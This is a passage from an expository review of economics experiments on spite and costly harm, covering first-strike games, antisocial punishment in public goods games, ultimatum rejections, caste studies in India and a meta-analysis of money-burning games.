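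People harmed partners more often when those partners had not bound themselves, as we would expect if they acted partly out of fear of being harmed. But Jauernig and Uhl also found that attacks on defenceless partners played an important role, and they conclude that spite drives much of the aggression after a competition.

Neither motive is completely isolated here. A partner who could have promised peace but didn't may seem hostile, so people may have been reacting to that refusal as well as to the danger. A defenceless partner was also a recent rival, so anyone who resented losing to them or wanted to keep competing had a reason to burn the partner's money that strangers in a joy-of-destruction game would lack.

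### When striking first protects the striker

In a first-strike game, unlike the joy-of-destruction game, attacking a partner also protects one's own money, because the first player to attack leaves the other unable to attack. Even someone who cares only about their own payoff may therefore attack out of fear.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi ran such a game in 2013. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes it and repeats it with smaller losses. In the original game, two players each had 1,500 yen, and either could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

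Suppose a self-interested player thinks that the partner will press with probability q, and that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. Holding back yields 1,500 − 1,000q on average. Pressing yields 1,400 if the partner holds back and an average of 950 if both press, which averages to 1,400 − 450q. Pressing is therefore better when q is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A fairly small fear of attack is enough to justify attacking, and knowing that others reason this way increases the fear.

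When both players in a pair had a button that would harm the other, about half of the participants pressed it. When only one player had a button, just one of 26 (4 per cent) did. Jeon and Mago also report that when players could defend themselves instead of attacking, most of those who had previously attacked chose defence. Defence left the other player unharmed, so someone who enjoyed the other's loss would have had little reason to choose it.

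In the 2017 experiment, 176 Japanese students had 1,000 yen each, and an attack cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 500. By the same calculation, a self-interested player should now attack only if q is above one third. As expected, fewer people attacked (19.3 per cent). But the price of destroying one yen also rose from 0.1 to 0.2 yen, which would have discouraged some spiteful players too, so the result does not prove that fear was the reason.

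The students' questionnaire answers point more clearly to fear. On a seven-point scale, attackers rated their concern that the partner would press first at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for those who held back. Only five of the 176 students, all of them attackers, said they would be more satisfied with attacking successfully and keeping 900 yen than with mutual peace and 1,000 yen each.

Another 14, of whom 12 had attacked, said they would be equally satisfied with either outcome. Taken literally, their answers imply some spite, since a person who is indifferent between 1,000 yen each and 900 for themselves with 500 for the partner has s = 0.2. But they may have thought that 100 yen, less than a dollar, was too little to affect their satisfaction. About 3 per cent of the students were spiteful or competitive enough to pay the 100 yen if we count only the five, and about 11 per cent if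 we count all 19.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, made the threat much more severe. Players built up earnings over many rounds and could "deactivate" their partner in any round. The victim lost all their earnings, could earn little afterwards and could no longer retaliate. When both players had this power, 77.8 per cent of them used it, according to Jeon and Mago, but nobody did when only one player had it.

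Most of the strikes in the two-sided game came in the first round. Pairs who got through that round peacefully were much less likely to attack each other later, presumably because a partner who had passed up the chance to strike seemed less dangerous. Abbink and de Haan conclude that there was no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. The fear was mistaken in that nobody attacked when they had nothing to fear, but it was reasonable once most players were acting on it.

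The safety of a first strike also matters. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), players could buy weapons in each round. If two players had equal numbers of weapons, a strike by either destroyed both, but a player with more weapons could strike safely for 1.50 Australian dollars. Strikes were much more common when one player began with half a weapon and the other with none, so that the two could never be equal. The stronger player could have stayed ahead by continuing to buy weapons, but a single strike ended both the threat and the expense of guarding against it. A player might therefore strike to save money later, without any wish to hurt the other.

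### Harming someone who cannot strike back

Two experiments found more destruction in one-sided games. In *Destructor Game*, Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse (2012) paired each potential destroyer with a passive partner who could not retaliate. Destroying was free, and random losses helped to conceal it. About 15 per cent of the potential destroyers chose to destroy, which Kessler and colleagues interpret as evidence that some people find destruction intrinsically pleasurable. In an online experiment with more than 400 people in the United States, Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago (2026) found that about 11 per cent destroyed money when doing so was free and they knew nothing about the other person.

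| Experiment | Destruction when only one side can strike | When both can | Cost to the striker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 0% | 77.8% | Some |
| Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi | 4% | About 50% | 100 yen to destroy 1,000 |
| Kessler and colleagues | 15.5% | Not tested | None |
| Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago | About 11% | Not tested | None |

The most obvious difference is that destruction was free in the two experiments with the higher one-sided rates. Some of those who destroyed may have had a spiteful preference too weak to pay for, but others may have had none. In the reciprocity formula, a passive partner's kindness is zero, so the reciprocal term disappears and the player gets the same utility from destroying as from holding back. Nearly half of Staněk's students were reciprocal. If similar people took part in these games, even a small fraction of the reciprocal players destroying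 out of curiosity or boredom would account for much of the 11 to 15 per cent.

This may also explain why so few of Staněk's students harmed a partner they knew had been peaceful, even though harming them was also free. Such a partner had been kind by the formula's definition, so reciprocal students had a positive reason to spare them.

The size of the victim's potential loss probably matters as well. People may feel much worse about wiping out everything a partner has earned over many rounds than about destroying part of one small payment, whereas the simple spite formula implies that greater damage for the same cost makes an attack more attractive. Abbink and de Haan's players may have refrained for this reason, even if some of them would have enjoyed doing less damage. Kessler's destroyers could also blame the loss on chance, which may have made them feel less guilty, although the failed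 replication makes this less certain.

Some of the spread could be due to chance. Only 26 people played the one-sided version of Simunovic's game, and in a sample that small, a true rate of 11 per cent would produce one striker or none about a fifth of the time. The 4 per cent observed there is therefore compatible with the rate in Chowdhury's much larger experiment.

Two-sided games can also exaggerate the role of fear in ordinary money burning. In the first-strike games, a frightened player had a selfish reason to attack, but Abbink and Herrmann's players had none. The falls from 77.8 per cent to nothing and from about half to 4 per cent show how strongly people respond when attacking offers protection, not how many would pay to retaliate in advance when it doesn't.

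The best evidence for spiteful preferences comes from people who pay to harm someone they have no reason to fear. Abbink and Herrmann's hidden treatment provides some, if the 11 per cent who destroyed without expecting to be harmed reported their expectations honestly. The Rennes experiment provides more, since at least 20 of its 103 deciders burned the points of a defenceless person who had no more than they did. That is a far higher share than in Simunovic's one-sided game, although harm cost twice as much per unit in Rennes. However, each decider in Rennes made a series of choices about destroying points, which may have encouraged them to do so at least once, and some may only have wanted to end up with more points than the other person.

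## Costly punishment of free riders and of cooperators

In most money-burning games, the victim has done nothing before losing the money. In a public goods game with a punishment stage, each player learns how much the others contributed to the group and can then pay to harm any of them. Players who want to retaliate against free riders should target those who gave little, while players who simply enjoy harm have no reason to spare those who gave a lot.

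### One round with numbers

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical public goods game. Four players have 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the group receives 1.6 in total.

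Suppose three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth, a free rider, contributes nothing. The project pays each of the four 0.4 × 60 = 24 tokens. The contributors end up with 24, while the free rider, who kept 20, has 44. If the free rider had contributed too, all four would have 32.

In the punishment stage, each token that a player spends destroys three of the target's tokens, a price of harm of 0.33.

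| | Each contributor | Free rider |
|---|---|---|
| **Before punishment** | 24 | 44 |
| **After each contributor spends 2 on the free rider** | 22 | 26 |

The free rider now has 26 tokens, less than the 32 they would have had by contributing. If players expect punishment on this scale, they can expect to earn more by contributing than by free riding.

Free riders can also punish. If the free rider in this example spends 2 tokens to punish a contributor, the free rider has 42 left and the contributor has 18. This is antisocial punishment, paying to reduce the payoff of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

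Purely selfish players would never punish in the last round, because they would gain nothing. With no punishment to fear, they would contribute nothing and finish with 20 tokens each. But if the same group plays again, punishment can be profitable. A contributor who spends 2 tokens and turns a free rider into a full contributor gains 8 tokens in every later round. An experimenter who wants to find out whether people punish without hope of gain therefore has to keep them from meeting again.

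### Altruistic punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied costly punishment in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Players changed groups after every round and never met the same person twice. They had 20 units of money per round, and a punisher gave up one unit to take three from the target, according to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not.

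*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reported that players contributed much more when they could punish one another. Among players who changed groups at random, the average contribution was 3.7 of 20 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it, according to *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004). In the final round, the averages were 1.9 and about 12.

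Fehr and Gächter called the punishment altruistic because the punisher pays for it and the people who meet the free rider in later rounds benefit. In Hamilton's table, the same act is spite towards the free rider and altruism towards those later partners.

The term "altruistic punishment" describes the effect of punishing free riders, which may not be what the punisher wants. In the experiment reported in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players learned about punishments only at the end of the session, when it was too late to change their behaviour. They still paid to punish, so they can't have done it just to help the free rider's next partners. They also cooperated as much as players who saw the punishments after every round, presumably because they expected others to punish free riders.

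These punishers probably just wanted the free rider to lose money. Their motive resembles a spiteful preference, except that it may depend on what the free rider did.

### Rejected ultimatum offers

The same question arises in the ultimatum game, where spite, inequality aversion or a wish to retaliate could each explain a rejected offer. Spite and inequality aversion, in their simple forms, depend only on payoffs, so a responder with either motive should treat an offer of 2 out of 10 the same way regardless of its source. A responder who wants to retaliate should reject the offer only if someone is to blame for it.

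In a 1995 ultimatum game study, Sally Blount told some responders that a random device had chosen the split. They were willing to accept smaller shares than responders who thought a self-interested proposer had chosen it.

In a 2003 experiment, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher limited what the proposer could offer. When the proposer could have offered 5, 44 per cent of responders rejected an offer of 2 out of 10. This fell to 18 per cent when the proposer had no alternative, and to 9 per cent when the only alternative was to offer nothing.

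Retaliation therefore seems to explain most of these rejections. A person spiteful or envious enough to give up 2 to destroy 8 should reject the offer in all three cases, so such people probably made up no more than about a tenth of responders. This is half the share that Levine classed as spiteful from ultimatum data. The low share also fits Charness and Rabin's experiment, in which almost everyone accepted a 20–80 split that nobody had proposed.

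Some people may reject offers in the ultimatum game out of spite. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* distinguishes altruistic from spiteful punishers and reports that two reward-related brain regions were larger in the spiteful ones. The researchers infer that spiteful punishers look forward to the target's suffering, and speculate that these punishers see a low offer as an attempt to lower their status. But the size of a brain region is weak evidence of what someone enjoys.

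### When harm costs as much as it destroys

Rejecting a low ultimatum offer always narrows the gap between the two players. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, designed a game in which punishment sometimes could not change it. Students in Zurich played a prisoner's dilemma once, in anonymous groups of three. Each player's payoff was:

| | Neither of the others cooperates | One of the others cooperates | Both of the others cooperate |
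|---|---|---|---|
| **Player defects** | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| **Player cooperates** | 12 | 24 | 36 |

Defecting earns a player 8 more tokens whatever the others do, but costs each of the others 12.

Players could then pay to reduce each other's payoffs, by at most 25 tokens per target. In the cheap version, which 120 students played, removing one token cost 0.4 tokens if the target had defected and 0.3 if the target had cooperated. In the expensive version, which 93 other students played, removing one token always cost one token.

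Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each and one defector has 44. The table shows how the gap between the defector and one cooperator changes when either punishes the other.

| Punishment | Price of harm | Defector | Cooperator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| Defector spends 3 | 0.3 | 41 | 14 | 27 |
| Defector spends 3 | 1 | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| Cooperator spends 4 | 0.4 | 34 | 20 | 14 |
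| Cooperator spends 4 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

If each token a punisher spends destroys f of the target's tokens, spending c tokens changes the gap between the two players' payoffs by (f − 1)c. When f is 1, punishment leaves the gap unchanged, so someone who punishes to get further ahead, or to fall less far behind, should stop punishing.

Players stated in advance how much they would punish for every combination of choices the other two might make. The percentages who punished were:

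| Who punished whom | Cheap version | Expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Most cooperators punished defectors whether punishment was cheap or expensive. In the cheap version, those who punished took an average of 8.3 tokens from a defector, which cost them about 3.3. In the expensive version they still took 8.0, though this cost them 8.0, roughly two and a half times as much.

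Inequality aversion can't explain this, because the expensive punishment left the gap unchanged. Levine's model can't explain it either, because its weights never go below −1. Of the models discussed so far, Rotemberg's comes closest, since an angry person in it is just willing to pay this price. But linear models predict all-or-nothing punishment, whereas most punishers took fewer than 10 of the 25 tokens they could have taken. Cooperators seem to have had a particular amount of punishment in mind and paid whatever it cost.

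Cooperators' punishment was also severe enough to deter defection. In the version where punishment was cheap, each cooperator took an average of 5.7 tokens from a defector, counting cooperators who did not punish. A defector facing two cooperators would therefore lose 11.4 tokens on average, more than the 8 gained by defecting.

In the cheap version, 16 of the 47 defectors punished cooperators, who had just helped them and had less money than they did. In the expensive version, none of the 46 defectors punished a cooperator, and only one punished another defector. Falk and colleagues conclude that defectors punished to increase their lead.

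That conclusion fits the data, but so does ordinary spite. A defector with a fixed s of 0.5 would punish at a price of 0.3 or 0.4 but not at 1, even if they cared only about the victim's loss and not about relative payoffs. The two motives can produce identical choices at every price. The results still show that defectors were much more sensitive to price than cooperators.

Defectors' choice of targets provides a little more evidence of competition. Slightly more of them punished other defectors than punished cooperators, although the difference could be chance. Simple spite should have led them to punish cooperators at least as often, because harming cooperators cost less. A defector is already well ahead of the cooperators but level with other defectors, so one who wants to finish first has more reason to attack another defector.

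The lower price for harming cooperators tested another theory, by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in which people compare their own payoff with the group's total. Someone with this motive doesn't care whose money they destroy, so they should choose the cheapest target. But 45 of the 73 cooperators in the cheap version punished only defectors, and five punished both.

Asking people to decide in advance how they would respond to every case may have exaggerated antisocial punishment. When 102 other students responded to what their partners had actually done, four defectors punished cooperators. That is 17.4 per cent, half the earlier rate, but there were only 23 defectors. Cooperators punished defectors about as often as before but nearly twice as severely.

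A recent experiment also suggests that people who punish free riders are not mainly trying to equalize payoffs. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, measured 320 people's dislike of inequality and then had them play a public goods game once, in groups of four. Some groups began with equal endowments and others with very unequal ones. In half the groups, a tax redistributed money before the punishment stage. People who disliked inequality more were no more likely to punish free riders, and redistribution did not significantly reduce punishment. In an unplanned analysis of the groups with unequal endowments, richer players received more punishment only when there was no tax, so inequality may matter when it is extreme.

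### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran the four-player game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Participants did not learn who had punished them.

Students in different cities punished free riders to a fairly similar extent but differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in some cities did very little of this, while students in others punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free riders. The table lists seven of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

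| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions by about 9 tokens in Boston and Melbourne but did not raise them in Riyadh, Athens or Muscat. Across all 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. Allowing punishment produced no significant gain in five cities.

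Individual groups showed the same pattern. An extra point of punishment aimed at free riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher in later rounds, while an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower. Comparing only groups in the same city reduces the second figure to about 1.3 tokens.

Antisocial punishment may not have caused all of this difference. Contributions were already lower in the first round, before any punishment, in cities where students later punished antisocially. The students may have expected antisocial punishment, or weak norms of cooperation may have led them both to contribute less and to punish cooperators.

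*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) provides more direct evidence that expecting antisocial punishment discourages cooperation. In one of its experiments, 1,011 people decided whether to keep a sum of money or share it, knowing that an outsider could fine them $10. Paying outsiders to punish made people cooperate less. This effect disappeared when the rules let outsiders fine only those who had kept everything, so people seem to have feared that a paid punisher would fine them even if they shared.

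Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was stronger and people more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These findings are less certain than they appear, because the thousands of decisions came from only 15 countries and the calculation treats each group of students, not each country, as an independent observation. Many other differences between the countries could also explain the correlations. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but students in Chengdu did relatively little of it even though China has little political freedom.

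If two players both contribute nothing and one punishes the other, that also counts as antisocial punishment, because the target gave as much as the punisher. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data by each target's absolute contribution. People who gave more did not receive more punishment in any city. In most cities they received less, by about 0.05 to 0.10 tokens for each extra token contributed, but the relationship was not significant in Riyadh or Muscat. Players who contributed nothing sometimes punished cooperators, but they punished other free riders more often. Much of what looks like hostility to cooperation may therefore be free riders punishing each other.

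### Revenge and counter-punishment

Revenge could explain why people punish cooperators. Cooperators do much of the punishing of free riders, so a free rider who wants to retaliate will often target them, even without knowing who punished them. Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment people had received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they tended to hand out in the next. The pattern was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not significant in the other seven.

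Nikiforakis studied revenge more directly by adding a third stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish them in return. In the sessions where players changed groups every round, and so had nothing material to gain from revenge, they retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. In just over half of these cases they returned exactly as many points as they had received, and in 13 per cent they returned more. Reciprocity is a better explanation than simple enjoyment of harm, which would have given players no reason to match the original punishment.

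Letting players retaliate removed most of the benefit of punishment. In these three sessions, contributions averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens out of 20, compared with 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 when the same players could not punish. In a separate session where players could punish but not retaliate, contributions averaged 10.4. The final version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, that cooperation broke down, and that groups earned less than they did without any punishment. The threat of counter-punishment may have mattered more than its use, since players made only 136 of the 1,080 possible punishments.

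Revenge for earlier punishment can't explain why defectors punished cooperators in Falk's game, since they played only once. They may still have wanted to retaliate in advance, because most cooperators were going to punish them. But cooperators were nearly as likely to punish in the expensive version, so defectors had almost as much reason to retaliate, yet none of them punished a cooperator. If defectors were retaliating in advance, that motive was much weaker than the cooperators' desire to punish defection.

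### Third parties in Uttar Pradesh

Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade (2008), in *Spite and Development*, studied punishment by outsiders in villages in Uttar Pradesh, one of the poorest parts of India. Player A had 50 rupees, about a day's pay for unskilled work, and could send them to player B, who also had 50. If A did, the experimenters tripled the money, so B had 200 rupees and could either keep everything or give A half. Player C, the outsider, had 100 rupees and could pay 2 rupees to destroy 10 of B's, as many times as C liked. Nobody had harmed C or could punish C, so C had no reason for revenge.

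If B shared, all three players had 100. C had nothing to gain by punishing B, no inequality to reduce and no reason to be angry. Yet 61 to 73 per cent of the 205 men who played C paid to punish a B who had shared, depending on the castes of the three players. On average, C punished B more severely when B had kept everything.

At the same price of harm, 0.2, deciders in Rennes burned points in about a quarter of cases. Levine's estimates also imply a rate of only about 20 per cent here, because sharing marks B as an altruist. The villagers' explanations suggest both competition and spite. Some said they wanted "To reduce B compared to me", while others said imposing a loss "gives enjoyment".

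Other features of the experiment may have raised the rate. C could only punish or hold back, so some men may have thought the experimenters expected them to punish. The men also had to decide in advance what to do in each case. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which reports two meta-analyses, finds that this method increases antisocial behaviour, and it doubled the rate among Falk's defectors. Even if deciding in advance also doubled the rate here, about a third of these men would still have punished someone who had shared if they had not had to do so.

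Fehr and colleagues also report simpler games that Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey ran in the region. Each man decided once how much another man of similar caste status from his village would receive. The procedure kept his choice secret even from the experimenters.

| Harmful option (self, other) | Alternative (self, other) | High-caste men choosing harm | Low-caste men choosing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
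| 90, 70 | 90, 90 | 42% | 21% |
| 150, 100 | 160, 160 | 30% | 33% |
| 100, 100 | 110, 180 | 44% | 29% |

In the second row, about a third of the men gave up 10 rupees to deny another man 60, even though both would otherwise have had equal amounts. This supports spite as an explanation for punishment in the punishment game, because the men had seen nobody else's decision and could not expect retaliation. In the third row, envy could also be the reason, because the harmful option keeps the man who chooses it from ending up with less than the other.

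High-caste men were not consistently more hostile than low-caste men. When men could give up 10 rupees to raise the other man's payoff from 100 to 150, leaving both with 150, 83 per cent of high-caste men did so, compared with 53 per cent of low-caste men. In the punishment game, caste made no significant difference to how often men punished someone who had shared. But Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr (2009), in *Caste and Punishment*, found that low-caste men were much less willing than high-caste men to punish violations that hurt members of their own caste.

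The difference between high-caste and low-caste men was largest in a stag hunt. Two men earned 10 each if both cooperated and 7 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, he earned 3 and his partner earned 7. After five rounds together, 10 of 15 low-caste pairs were cooperating, but 3 of 16 high-caste pairs were. Fehr and colleagues see spite and envy as likely reasons.

Only strong spite could have this effect by itself. A man who deserts a cooperating partner gives up 3 rupees to cost the partner 7, which is worthwhile only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Weaker spite could still make him less willing to risk cooperating. A later study of 122 men in ten villages, by Hoff and others, suggests a different explanation. Ideas for India's *Social Identity* reports that culture strongly influenced how the men interpreted and responded to losing money when coordination failed. High-caste men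 may have taken a partner's failure to cooperate as an insult, in which case their later refusals were closer to retaliation than to spite.

### Do-gooders, status and spite

Players who contribute little may resent generous people for making them look bad. Herrmann and colleagues list this resentment as one possible motive for antisocial punishment. The reanalysis by Andrews offers some support, since players who gave 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to punish full contributors than players who gave 10 to 19 were. But players at every level of contribution punished those who gave nothing more often than those who gave everything. Defectors in Falk's study also didn't single out cooperators, which they would have done if resentment of generosity had been their main motive.

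Some antisocial punishment might be an attempt to increase cooperation. Someone who gave 10 tokens may punish another person who gave 10 because both could have given 20. This would explain why, in most of the 16 cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. It can't explain punishment of people who had already given everything, or punishment by defectors in a game they played only once.

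The review *Punishment* offers a more general explanation based on status. It argues that people often punish to bring their payoff or status up to the target's level or above it, and that much apparent spite serves this purpose. In the 16-city game, punishing cost the punisher a third of what the target lost, so a player could use it to get ahead of anyone, whatever that person had contributed. This account fits Falk's defectors well but not his cooperators, most of whom kept punishing when it could no longer improve their position relative to the defector.

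A competitive player should also choose targets with some care, but there is evidence that antisocial punishment is less deliberate. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people memorize numbers while they played a public goods game. Those with harder numbers were more likely to punish antisocially, but their punishment of free riders was no different. An impulse such as anger would explain this better than a calculated attempt to get ahead, though some of the distracted players may have lost track of who had contributed what.

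## When people destroy more and when less

In the experiments described so far, the share of players who paid to harm someone ranged from zero to more than three quarters. To see what explains such differences, Alexandros Karakostas, Emily Nhu Tran and Daniel Zizzo combined the results of 95 studies, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (2025). On average, people destroyed something in about 30 per cent of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20 per cent of the maximum.

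The first figure is the share of decisions in which someone destroyed money, and the second is the share of the money at risk that was destroyed. Suppose ten people can each destroy up to 10 units, and three of them destroy 5, 7 and 8 while the others destroy nothing. The first figure is 30 per cent, because three of the ten destroyed something, and the second is 20 per cent, because 20 of the 100 units are gone. The three destroyers took about two thirds of what they could have taken.

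Karakostas and colleagues left out ultimatum games, second-price auctions and public goods games with only one stage of punishment, because harm in those games is hard to interpret. The averages for the remaining games differ widely.

| Type of game | Treatments | How often people destroyed | Share of the maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendetta games | 16 | 60% | 51% |
| Contests with sabotage | 43 | 48% | 15% |
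| First-strike and mobbing games | 12 | 39% | 39% |
| Joy-of-destruction games | 82 | 34% | 29% |
| Choices between allocations | 18 | 25% | 21% |
| Money-burning games | 129 | 23% | 16% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | 46 | 14% | 6% |

In a vendetta game, two players take turns and can steal from each other at a cost, so every theft gives the victim a reason to steal back. That probably explains much of the 60 per cent. The lowest rates of destruction are in public goods games and similar dilemmas where players can punish each other and then retaliate. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that these games make people think about cooperating, whereas vendetta games encourage feuding.

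The 48 per cent figure for contests overstates spite, because sabotaging a rival can help a contestant win a prize. Karakostas and colleagues subtracted the sabotage a selfish player would choose from their measure of how much people destroyed, but not from their measure of how often. People also destroyed more often in joy-of-destruction games, where everyone starts with the same amount, than in money-burning games, even though inequality gives them a reason to destroy in the latter. The people in Rennes likewise burned more when they were level than when they were behind.

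### Why the average is a poor forecast

Some of the variation between treatments is due to chance, since even two identical experiments would give slightly different results. The I² statistic estimates the percentage of the variation that reflects real differences, and it was 99.95 per cent for the rate of destruction.

I² would also be close to 100 if the differences were small and the measurements very precise, so the estimated spread is a better measure of their size. True rates of destruction varied between treatments with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 or 6 points in a treatment of average size (67 participants). With a mean of 29 per cent and a spread that wide, the rate of destruction in a new experiment could easily be close to zero or as high as 70 per cent.

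The type of game is a weak guide to how much people destroy. Published joy-of-destruction games had a mean destruction rate of 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the plausible range runs from zero to over 60 per cent. The mean is therefore not a sound estimate of the share of people who are spiteful.

### Which features go with more destruction

Karakostas and colleagues then estimated how destruction varied with individual features of an experiment, holding the others constant. They did this for all the games and again for only the joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, which came from 51 studies. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points, with those not significant at the 5 per cent level in parentheses.

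| Feature | How often, all games | How often, joy-of-destruction and money-burning games | How much, joy-of-destruction and money-burning games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying costs money | (−2) | −6 | (−1) |
| Fair procedure for earning money | −9 | −9 | (+2) |
| Third parties can see the decision | (−15) | −20 | (−11) |
| Victim can see the decision | (+1) | (−3) | (0) |
| An authority urges destruction | (+13) | +23 | +25 |
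| One round instead of several | (−4) | +13 | +8 |
| Field instead of laboratory | +15 | +20 | +9 |
| Online instead of laboratory | (+8) | +17 | +13 |
| People decide in advance for every case | (+6) | (+2) | +11 |
| Published study | (−3) | −6 | −11 |

The effect of cost is surprisingly small. If people had a fixed spiteful weight s, charging them would stop everyone whose s was below the price of harm. Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that only about 6 people in 100 would destroy money for free but not pay to do it. But the analysis recorded only whether destruction cost anything, so it treats a price of 0.02 and a price of 1 as the same. Experiments that vary the price are more useful, but they disagree. Zizzo and Oswald's players, who could all attack one another, hardly responded to price when deciding whether to burn. Jeon and Mago report that people were more sensitive to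 price in Zizzo's later experiment, where nobody could both burn and be burned. Fear of being attacked may explain the difference.

The estimate that fair procedures reduce destruction by 9 points agrees with the experiments on undeserved earnings, but it depends on the statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, people destroyed slightly more often when the procedure was fair (31 per cent) than when it was unfair (26 per cent). Giving everyone the same endowment counts as a fair procedure, and treatments without inequality had a high rate of destruction (41 per cent). The reduction appears only after the analysis separates the effect of fairness from the effect of equality, which is difficult because the two often occur together.

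Only four treatments let third parties see what people did. The average destruction rate in these was 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when nobody could see. The adjusted estimate of −20 percentage points is very imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from about −2 to −37. In 186 treatments the victim could see the decision, and this made no detectable difference. The gap that Abbink and his co-authors found between open and hidden destruction therefore does not seem to be general, which fits the failed replication by Staněk and colleagues.

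The evidence on authority is even more limited, because all seven treatments come from one study, by Karakostas and Zizzo in 2016. They write in their discussion that pressure reduces destruction, but this must be a slip, since all their estimates are in the opposite direction.

Field experiments found more destruction than laboratory experiments, so the behavior is not limited to bored undergraduates. In most of the field experiments, though, farmers or villagers played a laboratory game, and researchers did not observe harm in ordinary life. Because the participants differed as well as the location, the comparison can't show whether an Indian villager or a Namibian farmer would behave differently on a university campus.

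Published studies found less destruction than unpublished ones, although Watson and colleagues had suspected that journals exaggerated spite by rejecting studies that failed to find it. In joy-of-destruction games, destruction averaged 30 per cent in published studies and 42 per cent in unpublished ones. This is fairly reassuring, but only 18 of the 95 studies were unpublished, and a search for papers can't find experiments that nobody wrote up.

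Karakostas and colleagues conducted their literature search between August and November 2020, so more recent experiments are missing. Experimenters who make destruction free, or who run their experiments in a village, also usually differ from other experimenters in ways that the analysis doesn't record, and more data would not remove this weakness. Experiments that change one condition at a time avoid it.

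### Scarcity in southern Namibia

Even a well-controlled experiment may leave it unclear why a condition increases destruction. People may be more afraid of being harmed, feel less guilty about doing harm, or want the harm more. Only the last is a stronger spiteful preference. Researchers can't measure that preference directly, so they have to rule out the other explanations, for example by asking players what they expect others to do or by giving them a target who can't hurt them.

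Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann did ask about expectations in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), published in final form as *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014). They studied 120 livestock farmers in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produces less than 100. Both groups were Nama, spoke the same language and grazed their animals on shared land. Differences in soil explain the gap in yields, and people rarely moved between the areas, so spiteful people are unlikely to have gathered on the poorer land.

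The farmers played one anonymous round of the joy-of-destruction game with the same numbers as the strangers' choice, in Namibian dollars. Each farmer started with 10 dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. In the poorer area 40 per cent paid to destroy, compared with 23.3 per cent in the richer one. Prediger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-sided test, which can detect only more destruction under scarcity. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference was clearer after the researchers adjusted for expectations and other characteristics.

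Their figures on expectations are the most interesting part of the study.

| Share who destroyed | Poorer area | Richer area |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who expected to be harmed | 93% | 69% |
| Farmers who did not | 22% | 7% |

Combined with the overall rates, these percentages imply that 15 of the 60 farmers in the poorer area and 16 of the 60 in the richer area expected harm. Scarcity did not make people more fearful, at least by this measure, so fear can't explain why farmers in the poorer area destroyed more. They were more likely to destroy whether or not they expected harm.

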